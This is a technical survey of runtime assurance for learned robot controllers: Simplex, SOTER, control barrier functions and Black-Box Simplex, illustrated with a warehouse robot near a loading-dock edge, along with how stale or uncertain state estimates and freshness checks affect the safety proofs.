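# Safety supervisors for learned robot controllers, with fresh state and redundant sensing

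## What a safety supervisor does and what it must know

A safety supervisor is a layer of software, sometimes with its own hardware, between the part of a robot that decides how to move and the motors that move it. Many times a second, it checks the latest command against recent measurements of where the robot is and what is near it. If the supervisor can show that the command is safe, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, a simpler behaviour such as braking takes over. This is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of keeping a system safe by checking an unverified component while the system runs and overriding it when necessary.

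The system has three components. The controller proposes commands; it may be a neural network, a planner or a mixture, and nobody relies on it for safety. The supervisor decides which command reaches the motors. The fallback is a simple, separately verified behaviour that takes over when the supervisor rejects the controller's command. These components often go by other names. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) call them the advanced controller, the decision module and the safe controller in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. The arrangement makes sense only if there are better grounds for trusting the supervisor and the fallback than for trusting the controller.

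### Why a learned controller is hard to verify

Engineers now train many robot controllers instead of writing them. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a worded instruction as input and output robot actions. Verifying a controller means showing that it meets a stated requirement, such as never hitting a person, in every situation it may encounter. An engineer can use the equations of motion to prove how far a robot will roll under a hand-written braking routine. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification of large networks has severe problems with scale and specification. Specification is difficult because the requirement concerns people, distances and speeds, while the network's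 input is pixels.

Testing can easily miss rare failures. Desai and colleagues flew a drone round four waypoints with an off-the-shelf autopilot, and round a figure of eight with a learned controller. Both controllers flew well for most of the mission, but the autopilot overshot into obstacles in a few fast manoeuvres, and the learned controller strayed dangerously from its path on some loops. Safety targets are strict, with commercial aviation counting a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying.

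A learned controller's good test results hold only for conditions like those tested. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists what can go wrong after testing: objects absent from the training data, small malicious changes to the input, and graphics processors that are fast on average but have highly variable delays.

A supervisor avoids most of this work. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that verifying the safety layer gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

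### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement comes from an ordinary industrial problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a way to raise yield and quality that needed only small edits to the control program. But the technician who wrote the program had left, the last attempt to edit it had stopped the whole process, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

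The standard protection for critical systems was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote. This guards against a broken computer but not against a bug, because every copy of the program has the same bug. Voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. New software installed on a minority of the computers has no effect, however good it is, but if it is installed on a majority, one bug in it brings the system down.

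Their answer, the Simplex architecture, pairs two programs that are "analytically redundant", meaning that both meet the same requirements without producing the same outputs. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are redundant in this way, since both keep airline passengers alive. A new program can run the plant while the plant stays within stated bounds, with an older, trusted program ready to take over. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright, and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not worsen it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a plasma deposition system, which is standard equipment in semiconductor manufacturing.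 *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) used analytically redundant controllers to upgrade real-time software while it ran.

In 2001 Sha published the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which gave the idea its best-known name. According to Foo, in slides with the same title, Sha found that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose someone has verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the list but not to add, change or delete items. A checker confirms that the result is in order, and a timer detects whether the program is late. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one does the job, so the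 output is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program.

Control is harder than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha therefore requires only a check that the simple controller will still be able to handle the state after the command. Unlike a list being sorted, a robot keeps moving while the programs run, so any check uses measurements that are already slightly out of date.

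The architecture makes no assumption about what the untrusted component contains, so it was easy to apply to neural networks as well as upgrades. Sha and colleagues expected that engineers could relax some of the checks once a new component had proved reliable. It is not obvious when engineers could do this for a learned controller that nobody can verify and that its makers may retrain at any time.

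### The robot at the loading dock

For example, suppose a warehouse robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and brakes that slow it at 1.0 m/s² is driving down an aisle towards a loading dock, where the floor ends in a drop. The supervisor checks the robot once every decision period, Δ = 0.05 s. The drop is on the map, but none of the robot's sensors detects it, so staying clear of the edge depends on localisation, the estimate of the robot's position on the map. People also walk in the aisle. They are not on the map, so the robot relies on obstacle sensors such as laser scanners and cameras to avoid them. The fallback is to brake to a standstill and stay there.

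The safe set contains every state in which no safety rule is broken: all wheels on the floor, no contact with a person. That is too weak a test for a supervisor. A robot 10 cm from the edge at full speed has broken no rule yet, and nothing can save it. What matters is the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the robot inside the safe set. For the edge, with distance d, speed v and braking deceleration a, the condition is

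d ≥ v² / (2a).

The robot needs 1.125 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, but only 0.5 m from 1.0 m/s. For people, the set also depends on how fast they are assumed to walk towards the robot. The names for these sets vary between papers and are easy to confuse. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set". *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "recoverable region" for the smaller set.

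De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, turn this into a rule for single commands. C is the recoverable set, and R(u, s) is the set of all states that command u can lead to from state s by the end of one decision period. The supervisor may pass u if R(u, s) ⊆ C. Engineers can rarely compute C exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove correct. Using a smaller set can cause false stops, where the supervisor intervenes even though the controller's command was safe. Maderbacher and colleagues attribute many unnecessary interventions to this approximation.

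The supervisor has only an estimate of the state s, which other software computes from sensor measurements. The estimate consists of the robot's position, heading and speed, and the distance and motion of nearby people. State age is the time since the sensors took those measurements, including processing and waiting time, and the state is fresh while its age is below a stated limit. At full speed the robot travels 7.5 cm between consecutive checks and 15 cm for every 0.1 s of state age.

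Redundant sensing means having two or more sources for the same quantity, to detect or tolerate a fault in one of them. The dock robot might estimate its position separately from a laser scanner and a camera. If the two estimates disagree by a metre, something is wrong and the robot should stop. If they agree, that is evidence that the position is right only to the extent that the two methods fail independently. Suppose both methods compare their measurements with the same map, and the map puts the dock edge a metre too far away. The two estimates agree, and the robot drives off the edge. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate sensors or channels fail together. The bug in every copy of a replicated program was another example.

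### Three ways to intervene

If the robot is about to leave the recoverable set while the controller still commands full speed ahead, the original Simplex response is to switch to the fallback, which brakes the robot. The controller gets control back later. The timing of that return needs care because, as Nesti and colleagues note, alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. Desai and colleagues return control only once the robot has reached a stricter inner region, so that the system does not switch back and forth at the boundary.

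A supervisor can also change the command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that search for the safe command closest to the controller's original one. Half a metre from the edge, such a filter would let the robot approach at up to about 1.0 m/s and leave it free to turn away. This makes the motion smoother and disrupts the task less, but it also lets the robot work right at the boundary of the recoverable set, where a small error in the state estimate does the most harm.

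The third option is to refuse one command and judge the next one afresh. The enforcer that de Niza and colleagues describe discards an unsafe command and sends a safe one for that period, such as an order for a drone to hover. Sending nothing is harmless when a robot is standing still, but a moving robot needs the replacement because it may otherwise carry on with the last command.

### Four premises

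Whichever way the supervisor intervenes, trust in it rests on four premises:

1. Every command to the motors passes through the supervisor.
2. The state it reads is correct and fresh within stated bounds.
3. The fallback works from the robot's present state.
4. The check and the fallback run in time.

Sha's paper of 2008 has a similar list of three (protection, timeliness, fault tolerance), with no separate entry for the state estimate.

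Whether every command passes through the supervisor depends largely on how the system is built. Sha and colleagues required the trusted unit to handle all communication between the untrusted program and the rest of the system. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and its Linux system in one virtual machine, and the sensing, monitor, fallback and motor outputs in another, so that a crash or break-in on the Linux side does not reach the motors directly. Evidence that commands cannot bypass the supervisor comes from design review, isolation tests and deliberate fault injection. Accident investigations can add to this evidence by exposing a path around the supervisor that the reviewers missed.

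The correctness and freshness of the state are much harder to ensure, and some of the best-known work assumes them. Desai and colleagues state that they assume the state estimators are trusted and accurate within bounds. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, concedes that Simplex could not have saved the early pendulum from a faulty sensor. Her own testbed used small cars that sometimes collided. She rebuilt the vision system that located them until it was correct at least 99% of the time, and made it output a confidence estimate so that a car stopped when its position was in doubt. The second change may matter more, because at twenty checks a second, a 1% error rate would still produce a wrong report every five seconds on average. Proofs can establish how much error and delay a supervisor tolerates, and freshness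 checks can reject old data, but determining whether real sensors stay within those limits requires error analysis of localisation and failure data on obstacle sensors.

Maderbacher and colleagues observe that many papers assume the fallback is verified but don't prove it, and so lose all the guarantees they promise. Even a proof covers only a model of the robot. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the dynamics for which engineers designed the fallback. If a wet floor halves the dock robot's braking, it needs 2.25 m to stop from full speed, and a supervisor still set for 1.125 m will act too late. Showing that the fallback is safe therefore requires braking tests on real floors with real loads and experience from deployed machines, as well as proofs.

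The supervisor's own code can miss its deadline. De Niza and colleagues kept a small drone inside a virtual fence with a check that ran on a general-purpose theorem prover, but they could not guarantee how long the check would take. They therefore added a short piece of verified code that runs just before the deadline and commands the drone to hover. This code stepped in when the check was slow, and the drone stayed inside the fence. A late command is based on old measurements, so designers have to decide in advance whether to use it or discard it. The main evidence on timing comes from analysis of worst-case running times and of how tasks share a processor, together with measurements on the robot under full load.

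Experiments with whole robots, in simulation or on a real floor, test the four premises together, but only in situations the experimenters thought to include. Reliability calculations estimate how often one of the premises will fail while the controller is also making a dangerous mistake. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must show that all four premises hold for the particular warehouse, floor and map.

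## Proofs for a supervisor that sees the true state

For several designs, researchers have proved that if the supervisor always knows the robot's exact position and speed, the robot never leaves the recoverable set, whatever its controller does. These proofs also assume an accurate model of the robot's motion and software that runs on time. The designs differ in what engineers must verify beforehand, how much the supervisor computes while the robot drives, and how early it steps in.

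### The SOTER theorem

Desai and colleagues proved such a theorem for SOTER. Their supervisor checks the robot's state but not individual commands. In a sample program in their paper, the controller sends a command every 10 ms and the supervisor runs every 150 ms, so about fifteen commands can reach the motors between two checks. The supervisor therefore has to account for any command the controller might send.

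Let C be the recoverable set. Let R(any, s, t) be the set of all states the robot could pass through within time t of state s, if the controller were free to send any commands within its range. Once every decision period Δ, the supervisor applies two rules:

- If the controller is in charge and R(any, s, 2Δ) ⊄ C, hand control to the fallback.
- If the fallback is in charge and s lies in the return set, a stricter region inside C, hand control back to the controller.

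The theorem covers systems that meet five conditions:

1. The supervisor runs every Δ, and the controller and the fallback each run at least that often.
2. The controller and the fallback drive the same outputs.
3. From anywhere in C, the fallback keeps the robot in C for ever.
4. From anywhere in C, the fallback eventually brings the robot into the return set and holds it there for at least Δ.
5. From anywhere in the return set, no commands can take the robot out of C within 2Δ.

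Desai and colleagues write φ_safe for C, but condition 3 can hold only in the recoverable set, not in the whole safe set.

The look-ahead is 2Δ because the fallback is a separate program with its own timer. Suppose the supervisor looked only Δ = 0.05 s ahead. At 1.5 m/s the dock robot covers 0.075 m in that time and needs 1.125 m to brake, so the supervisor would switch to the fallback when the robot was less than 1.2 m from the edge. A robot at 1.21 m passes the check. At the next check it is at 1.135 m, and the supervisor switches. But if the fallback ran just before the switch, its first braking command can come up to 0.05 s later, when the robot is at 1.06 m, and the robot stops 6.5 cm past the edge.

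With the 2Δ rule, the robot can travel 0.15 m before braking starts, so the supervisor must act 0.15 + 1.125 = 1.275 m before a fixed hazard. A robot at 1.28 m passes the check and is at 1.205 m at the next one. It starts braking at 1.13 m at the latest and stops 5 mm short of the hazard. De Niza and colleagues' enforcer needs to allow for only one period because it checks a particular command and substitutes a safe one within the same period.

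The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true at every moment. Either the fallback is in charge and the robot is in C, or the controller is in charge and no commands could take the robot out of C within Δ. Desai and colleagues show that the invariant survives from one check to the next in each of four cases:

- **The fallback keeps control.** It keeps the robot in C, by condition 3.
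- **The fallback hands control back.** The robot is in the return set, so no commands can take it out of C for 2Δ. The next check comes within Δ, so at least Δ is always left until then.
- **The controller keeps control.** The supervisor has just confirmed that no commands can take the robot out of C for 2Δ, and the same argument applies.
- **The controller loses control.** The invariant held just before the check, so the robot cannot leave C for another Δ. The fallback runs at least once in that time and keeps the robot in C from then on.

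For this argument, Desai and colleagues need to know only which outputs the controller can produce, not how it works, because the supervisor calculates the worst outcome those outputs could cause.

That one assumption still needs enforcing. If a fault let the dock robot reach 2 m/s, it would need 2 m to stop, and a supervisor designed for at most 1.5 m/s would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a clamp that forces every command into the permitted range. Engineers then have to trust the clamp as well.

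Planning for the worst command also makes the supervisor cautious. Suppose the dock robot can accelerate at 1.0 m/s² and is moving at 1.0 m/s. In 0.1 s it could cover 0.105 m and reach 1.1 m/s, from which it needs 0.605 m to stop. The supervisor therefore takes over when less than 0.71 m remains, even if the controller was about to brake and needed only 0.5 m. A longer decision period raises this threshold. With Δ = 0.5 s, it would be 2.625 m at full speed.

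Desai and colleagues apply the rule to a drone's battery charge as well as to distances. The supervisor subtracts the most charge that any commands could use in 2Δ from the current charge. If the remainder might not cover a descent from the drone's maximum height, the supervisor switches to a fallback that lands the drone. They also prove that several supervisors can work side by side if no two drive the same outputs, so engineers can verify the battery, the route planner and the motor commands separately. They leave open what to do when one supervisor's switch to its fallback requires another to switch as well.

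The theorem is short because most of the difficulty is in showing that its conditions hold. One condition is that the fallback keeps the robot in C whenever it starts there. Desai and colleagues leave proving this to existing reachability tools, which compute the states a system can reach. The timing condition also matters, since drones in their simulations crashed when the fallback did not run in time.

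### Returning control to the controller

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is acceptable for a factory process that a technician can restart, but a warehouse robot would be of little use if it never resumed work after the fallback first took over. Returning control to the learned controller is called reverse switching.

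In SOTER, the return set determines whether the learned controller gets control back. Suppose the dock robot has stopped 5 mm from the edge. If the controller took over and accelerated toward the edge at 1.0 m/s² for 0.1 s, the robot would move 5 mm and need another 5 mm to stop. The return set must therefore begin at least 1 cm from the edge. If the fallback cannot reverse, a robot stopped at 5 mm never gets its controller back unless someone moves it. The robot remains safe, because the safety proof does not use condition 4.

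A return set that starts at exactly 1 cm would satisfy the theorem but work badly, because the controller could repeatedly creep forward, lose control and regain it. A stricter return set means fewer switches but keeps the slower fallback running for longer. Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose the return set.

Others have tried different tests for when to return:

- Phan and colleagues either simulate the robot under its controller for a number of steps and return control if no new switch would occur, or wait until the robot is a set distance from the switching boundary.
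- Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, impose a minimum time under the fallback. Their pavement delivery robot has a learned controller, and they want it to settle before that controller resumes.
- The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

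These choices affect performance rather than safety, as long as the supervisor never returns control when it would immediately have to take it back. Phan and colleagues explicitly require this.

While the fallback is in control, they also retrain the controller so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake. In a simulated pendulum task, they trained some controllers on the fallback's action in place of each unrecoverable one. These controllers produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that learned from their own bad actions, with a penalty attached, produced none. Correcting a controller's bad actions during training without penalizing them can apparently leave it dependent on the correction.

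### Control barrier functions

Switching is abrupt, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a car whose only intervention is full braking is unpleasant to ride in, and that rapid switching can wear out the actuators. A control barrier function lets the supervisor intervene gradually.

It is a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside. For the dock robot, with distance d, speed v and braking deceleration a, a suitable choice is

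h = 2ad − v².

Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, with a = 1, for a car driving towards a wall. At 1.5 m/s it reaches zero at d = 1.125 m, the braking distance. To keep the robot in the set, the supervisor permits only commands u that satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so h never becomes negative.

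Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proved that the existence of such a function is enough to keep a system in its set. They also built the inequality into an optimisation that a computer can solve while the system runs. As a safety filter, it takes the controller's command u_c and finds

the u that minimises ‖u − u_c‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and the limits of the motors.

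This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in u. If the controller's command already satisfies the constraints, the supervisor passes it unchanged.

For the dock robot the answer fits on one line. If u is the forward acceleration, then ḣ = −2av − 2vu, and while the robot moves forward the inequality becomes

u ≤ −a + γh / (2v).

The filter sends the smaller of this bound and the controller's command. When the controller wants to hold its speed, the filter first intervenes at d = v²/(2a) + v/γ. With γ = 10 per second and v = 1.5 m/s, this distance is 1.275 m, the same as under SOTER, because 1/γ happens to equal 2Δ. With γ = 1 per second, the filter first intervenes at 2.625 m, and if the robot is still at full speed 2 m from the edge, the filter commands only 0.42 m/s² of braking. Engineers can therefore choose a smaller γ to make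 braking earlier and gentler.

The mathematics assumes that the command can change continuously, but a computer holds each command for a whole period. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this by predicting h at the end of the period and subtracting a bound on the prediction error. The supervisor switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is too close to its operating limits. For the dock robot at constant full speed, the prediction gives a threshold of 1.20 m, which is 7.5 cm less than SOTER's because the supervisor evaluates the command that the controller actually proposes and can replace it at once.

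Finding h is the hard part. Hobbs and colleagues report that the available methods scale poorly to complex systems and can produce sets much smaller than the true recoverable set. Damare and colleagues automated the search in two ways. One method works only for polynomial equations of motion. The other trains a small neural network as a candidate for h and then verifies it.

Even with a good h, the optimisation may have no solution. Suppose the dock robot carries a tall load that tips over if it brakes harder than 0.6 m/s². At the boundary, the robot must brake at 1.0 m/s² to stop before the edge, which would tip the load, so no command satisfies both constraints. The engineer should have used a = 0.6 in h, which raises the braking distance from 1.125 m to 1.875 m. Such conflicts are harder to spot in a more complicated robot. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions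 in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for linear systems that certify that a solution exists throughout a given region.

A filter can also keep the robot safe but leave it stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a controller that would reach its goal without a filter may not reach it with one, because the combination can have new resting points that attract the robot. For example, if the goal lies directly behind a pillar, the controller keeps commanding the robot forward, the filter removes the forward motion, and the robot stands in front of the pillar until a person rescues it.

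### Black-Box Simplex

SOTER needs a verified fallback, and a barrier filter needs a verified h. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid both by checking a complete escape plan at run time. A plan is a list of commands, the last of which the robot can repeat for ever, such as an order to stay still. It is permanently safe if following it never breaks a safety rule, under every disturbance that the model allows. The supervisor always keeps one such plan in store. In each period:

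1. The controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback, which here is a planner that may contain errors, writes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to reach safety.
3. The supervisor simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
4. The supervisor sends the first command of the stored plan to the motors and removes it from the list.

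The safety proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start. After the robot carries out one command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state, and the supervisor replaces it only with a plan that has passed the check. The proof still holds if the planner crashes or the simulation takes too long, because the supervisor continues with the stored plan. Reverse switching needs no separate rule, since every new plan that passes starts with the controller's own command.

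At the dock, a plan might be to follow the controller for 0.05 s, then brake, then stay still. At full speed that takes 0.075 + 1.125 = 1.20 m. If the robot is 1.19 m from the edge and the controller still commands full speed, the new plan fails the check. The stored plan's next step is braking, so the robot stops 6.5 cm from the edge.

A supervisor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, on transparency. It shows that the controller always keeps control if three conditions hold: the controller proposes only commands from which an escape exists, the planner finds an escape plan whenever there is one, and the supervisor recognises every safe plan. Real planners won't always find an escape plan when one exists, so in practice it matters how often the supervisor intervenes unnecessarily.

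In their first case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots that start on a circle of radius 10 and cross to the opposite side. They deliberately weakened the controller and the planner by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the planner produced a plan with crossing paths. The supervisor rejected it and used the stored plan to separate the robots. With twelve, the supervisor rejected new plans ten times. All twelve robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

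The check in this study, as the paper states it, is not quite correct. The supervisor tests whether the robots' straight-line paths cross after the plan ends, to show that the robots stay apart for ever. But two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines 0.1 apart would pass far closer than 1.7 without their paths crossing. Nothing went wrong in the reported runs, but Black-Box Simplex requires the check, rather than the fallback, to be proven correct, and its theorem doesn't guarantee safety if the check is wrong.

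The other case study uses a better test, which checks that the distance between every pair of aircraft has been growing for several seconds. If the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, that distance will keep growing. Simulated F-16s fly across a circle, and the planner is a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system covers only two aircraft at a time. With three, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet, while the supervised group stayed at least 1,602 feet apart under a 1,500-foot rule. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft safely apart, by at least 5,342 feet, but the supervised group flew much straighter routes and came within 1,600 feet of one another. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while the supervised aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart by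 circling as if at a roundabout, a behavior nobody had programmed.

These results are good evidence that the design copes with bad controllers and planners, but weak evidence about real aircraft. The supervisor predicted motion with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft, so its predictions could hardly be wrong.

### What each approach costs

All three approaches need an accurate model of the robot. The table lists their other requirements and how far from the edge each supervisor first overrides a command to hold 1.5 m/s.

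| Approach | Verified beforehand | Computed every period | First override |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | The fallback, for every state in C | Whether any commands could leave C within 2Δ | 1.275 m |
| Barrier filter | h, and that some permitted command always satisfies the inequality | A small optimisation | 1.275 m (γ = 10), 2.625 m (γ = 1) |
| Black-Box Simplex | The check and one initial plan | A simulation of the whole plan | 1.20 m |

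Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, measured how such choices affect computing time. They ran four supervisors on the same simulated docking task and averaged the results over 100 simulations. A supervisor that switched at the edge of a precomputed set was the fastest. A barrier filter on the same set took 3.25 times as long. Supervisors that simulated the fallback's path took 11.31 times as long with switching and 13.33 times as long with a filter. The simulated paths covered only 5 seconds, but by the paper's figures the spacecraft needs two minutes to stop from its top speed, so simulating a full stop would take more computing time.

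Whether the extra computing can be done in time depends on the system. Mehmood and colleagues report that their F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. Simulating one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft would therefore take about 16 seconds if the laptop handled them in turn, which is longer than the 2 seconds between their supervisor's decisions. Faster code or more processors would help. If the check is late, the aircraft remain safe, but they follow the stored plan instead of the controller's commands.

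For the dock edge, a precomputed rule is clearly better because the recoverable set is a one-line formula. Run-time simulation is worth using when nobody can compute that set in advance, as with the fifteen F-16s, whose 240 combined state variables are far too many for the usual methods.

The approaches can differ in conservatism by more than the distances in the table show. At 1.0 m/s with the controller holding its speed, Black-Box Simplex needs 0.55 m and SOTER needs 0.71 m, because Black-Box Simplex doesn't have to assume that the controller might suddenly accelerate. But it is only as permissive as its planner, and makes a false stop if the planner misses an escape that exists.

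### The exact state

Every calculation in these proofs starts from the robot's state. SOTER computes where the robot could go from s, the barrier filter evaluates h at x, and Black-Box Simplex simulates a plan from the present position and speed. Phan and colleagues assume that the whole state is available ("full observability") and note that reconstructing it from partial measurements is error-prone. Desai and colleagues assume that their state estimators are accurate within bounds, but their switching rule starts from a single state and does not include those bounds.

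At the dock, overestimating the distance to the edge by 10 cm is enough to break the theorem's safety guarantee. The supervisor reads 1.28 m when the true distance is 1.18 m, so it lets the controller continue. It switches to the fallback at the next check, and in the worst case braking starts 1.03 m from the edge. The robot needs 1.125 m to stop, so it goes 9.5 cm over the edge, even though its controller, supervisor and fallback have all behaved as the proof requires.

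## Proofs when the state is old or uncertain

A supervisor can tolerate a 10 cm error if it checks each command against every state the robot might be in, not just the most likely one. This set of possible states must account for measurement error and for how far the robot and nearby people may have moved since the measurement. If the set always contains the true state, much of the reasoning for a known state still applies. But poor data make the set larger, so the supervisor intervenes earlier and makes more false stops.

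### Carrying an old measurement forward

Suppose localisation reports that the dock robot was 1.60 m from the edge 0.2 s ago. The robot has moved at most 0.30 m since then, so it is now at least 1.30 m from the edge. SOTER's threshold at full speed was 1.275 m, so the robot may carry on. The threshold for the reported distance is therefore 0.30 + 1.275 = 1.575 m.

A state of the same age can raise the threshold more when the robot is below top speed, because the robot may have sped up since the measurement. At 1.0 m/s, with an acceleration of up to 1.0 m/s², the threshold for a fresh state was 0.71 m. If the state is 0.2 s old, the supervisor has to allow for 0.3 s of acceleration instead of 0.1 s. In that time the robot could cover 0.345 m and reach 1.3 m/s, from which it needs 0.845 m to stop, so the threshold rises to 1.19 m. The supervisor can reduce this increase by using its record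 of the commands it has passed since the measurement. If they all held the speed at 1.0 m/s, the robot has moved only 0.20 m and the threshold is 0.91 m, plus an allowance for motors that did not follow their commands exactly.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to verify a rule that also covers moving obstacles. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the obstacle exceeds

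v²/(2a) + wv/a + (f/a + 1)(fτ²/2 + τ(v + w)),

where v is the robot's speed, a its braking deceleration, f its greatest forward acceleration, w the obstacle's top speed and τ the longest time before the robot can react. The first two terms are the distances that the robot and the obstacle cover while the robot brakes. The last term covers the reaction time and the extra braking that any gain in speed makes necessary.

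The proof holds for every value of τ, so engineers can include the state age in τ. With τ = 0.3 s and a fixed hazard, the formula gives the same 1.575 m and 1.19 m as above. For a person who may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot at full speed needs 3.675 m with a fresh state and 4.275 m with one that is 0.2 s old. The age adds 0.60 m because both the robot and the person are moving. The proof guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any contact, so the person can still walk into it.

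Engineers can set a fixed age limit, such as 0.2 s, and always add the 0.30 m, or the supervisor can use the data's actual age, which avoids false stops when the data are recent. With the second method, a robot 5 m from the edge could drive at full speed for almost 2.5 s without a new position. Data about people need a much shorter limit, since someone may step out from behind a shelf.

### What a freshness check must test

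These calculations depend on knowing the observation's true age. If a scan waits 0.15 s in a queue and the supervisor measures its age from arrival, the robot may be 22.5 cm closer to the edge than the supervisor allows for. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, distinguish the age of an observation from the delay in computing an action, and point out that producing actions faster does not necessarily make the feedback fresher. For example, if a network plans fifty movements from one image and sends them at a hundred per second, the last movement is still based on an image about half a second old.

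The sensor and the supervisor may also have separate clocks. If the scanner's clock runs 0.02 s ahead, every scan looks 0.02 s younger than it is. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a design for checking industrial commands just before they take effect. The design requires a known limit on the difference between the clocks, because otherwise a command can pass the check after its deadline. With an age limit of 0.2 s and clocks that may differ by up to 0.02 s, the supervisor should reject any scan that looks older than 0.18 s.

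A larger clock error can put a timestamp in the future. The apparent age is then negative, and a check with only an upper limit accepts the message, even long after it has gone stale. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a central server sends commands to two robots, and each robot carries out a command only if

0 ≤ t_now − t_command ≤ T_valid.

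In practice the lower limit should be slightly below zero, or the robot will throw away good messages whenever the sender's clock is a few milliseconds ahead.

A sequence counter, which the sensor increases by one with every measurement, is a better way to find missing or repeated messages than timestamps alone. If scan 4,118 arrives after scan 4,119, the supervisor can ignore it. If 4,119 arrives twice, the second copy is not a new measurement.

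Timestamps and counters don't help if the wrong program adds them. If the scanner's driver hangs while another program keeps sending out the last scan, each time with a new timestamp and number, the robot passes every test so far but is driving on an old scan. Having the sensor itself add the time and number is therefore safer. The supervisor can also check the scan values. Real scans contain noise, so two identical scans in a row are suspicious, and if the wheels have rolled 7.5 cm towards a wall, the wall should be about 7.5 cm closer.

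A supervisor that runs only when a message arrives will stop if the messages stop. It needs its own timer so that it can keep checking the age of the last state and switch to the fallback when that age passes the limit.

Finally, the world may change between the check and the action. *Approved Too Late* (2026) covers software that asks a language model to approve changes to a running system. It distinguishes whether an action is acceptable when checked from whether the approval still holds when the system acts. For the dock robot, a 0.02 s delay between the check and the motors adds another 3 cm at full speed. Closing the gap completely is difficult. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a design that, in one mode, leaves the interval between the last check and the command's release uncovered, so a command can go out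 late by up to that interval. The stricter mode needs either a guard at the point of release or a time margin.

The same design handles changes that somebody has undone. Suppose a safety gate is closed at the check and at execution, but it opened in between. The two readings match, yet a person may now be inside. A version number that rises with every change reveals the opening, if the system recorded it.

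### Commands that are safe in every possible state

A measurement can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Let S be the set of states that the measurements cannot exclude. With C and R(u, s) as before, the supervisor may pass a command u only if

R(u, s) ⊆ C for every s in S.

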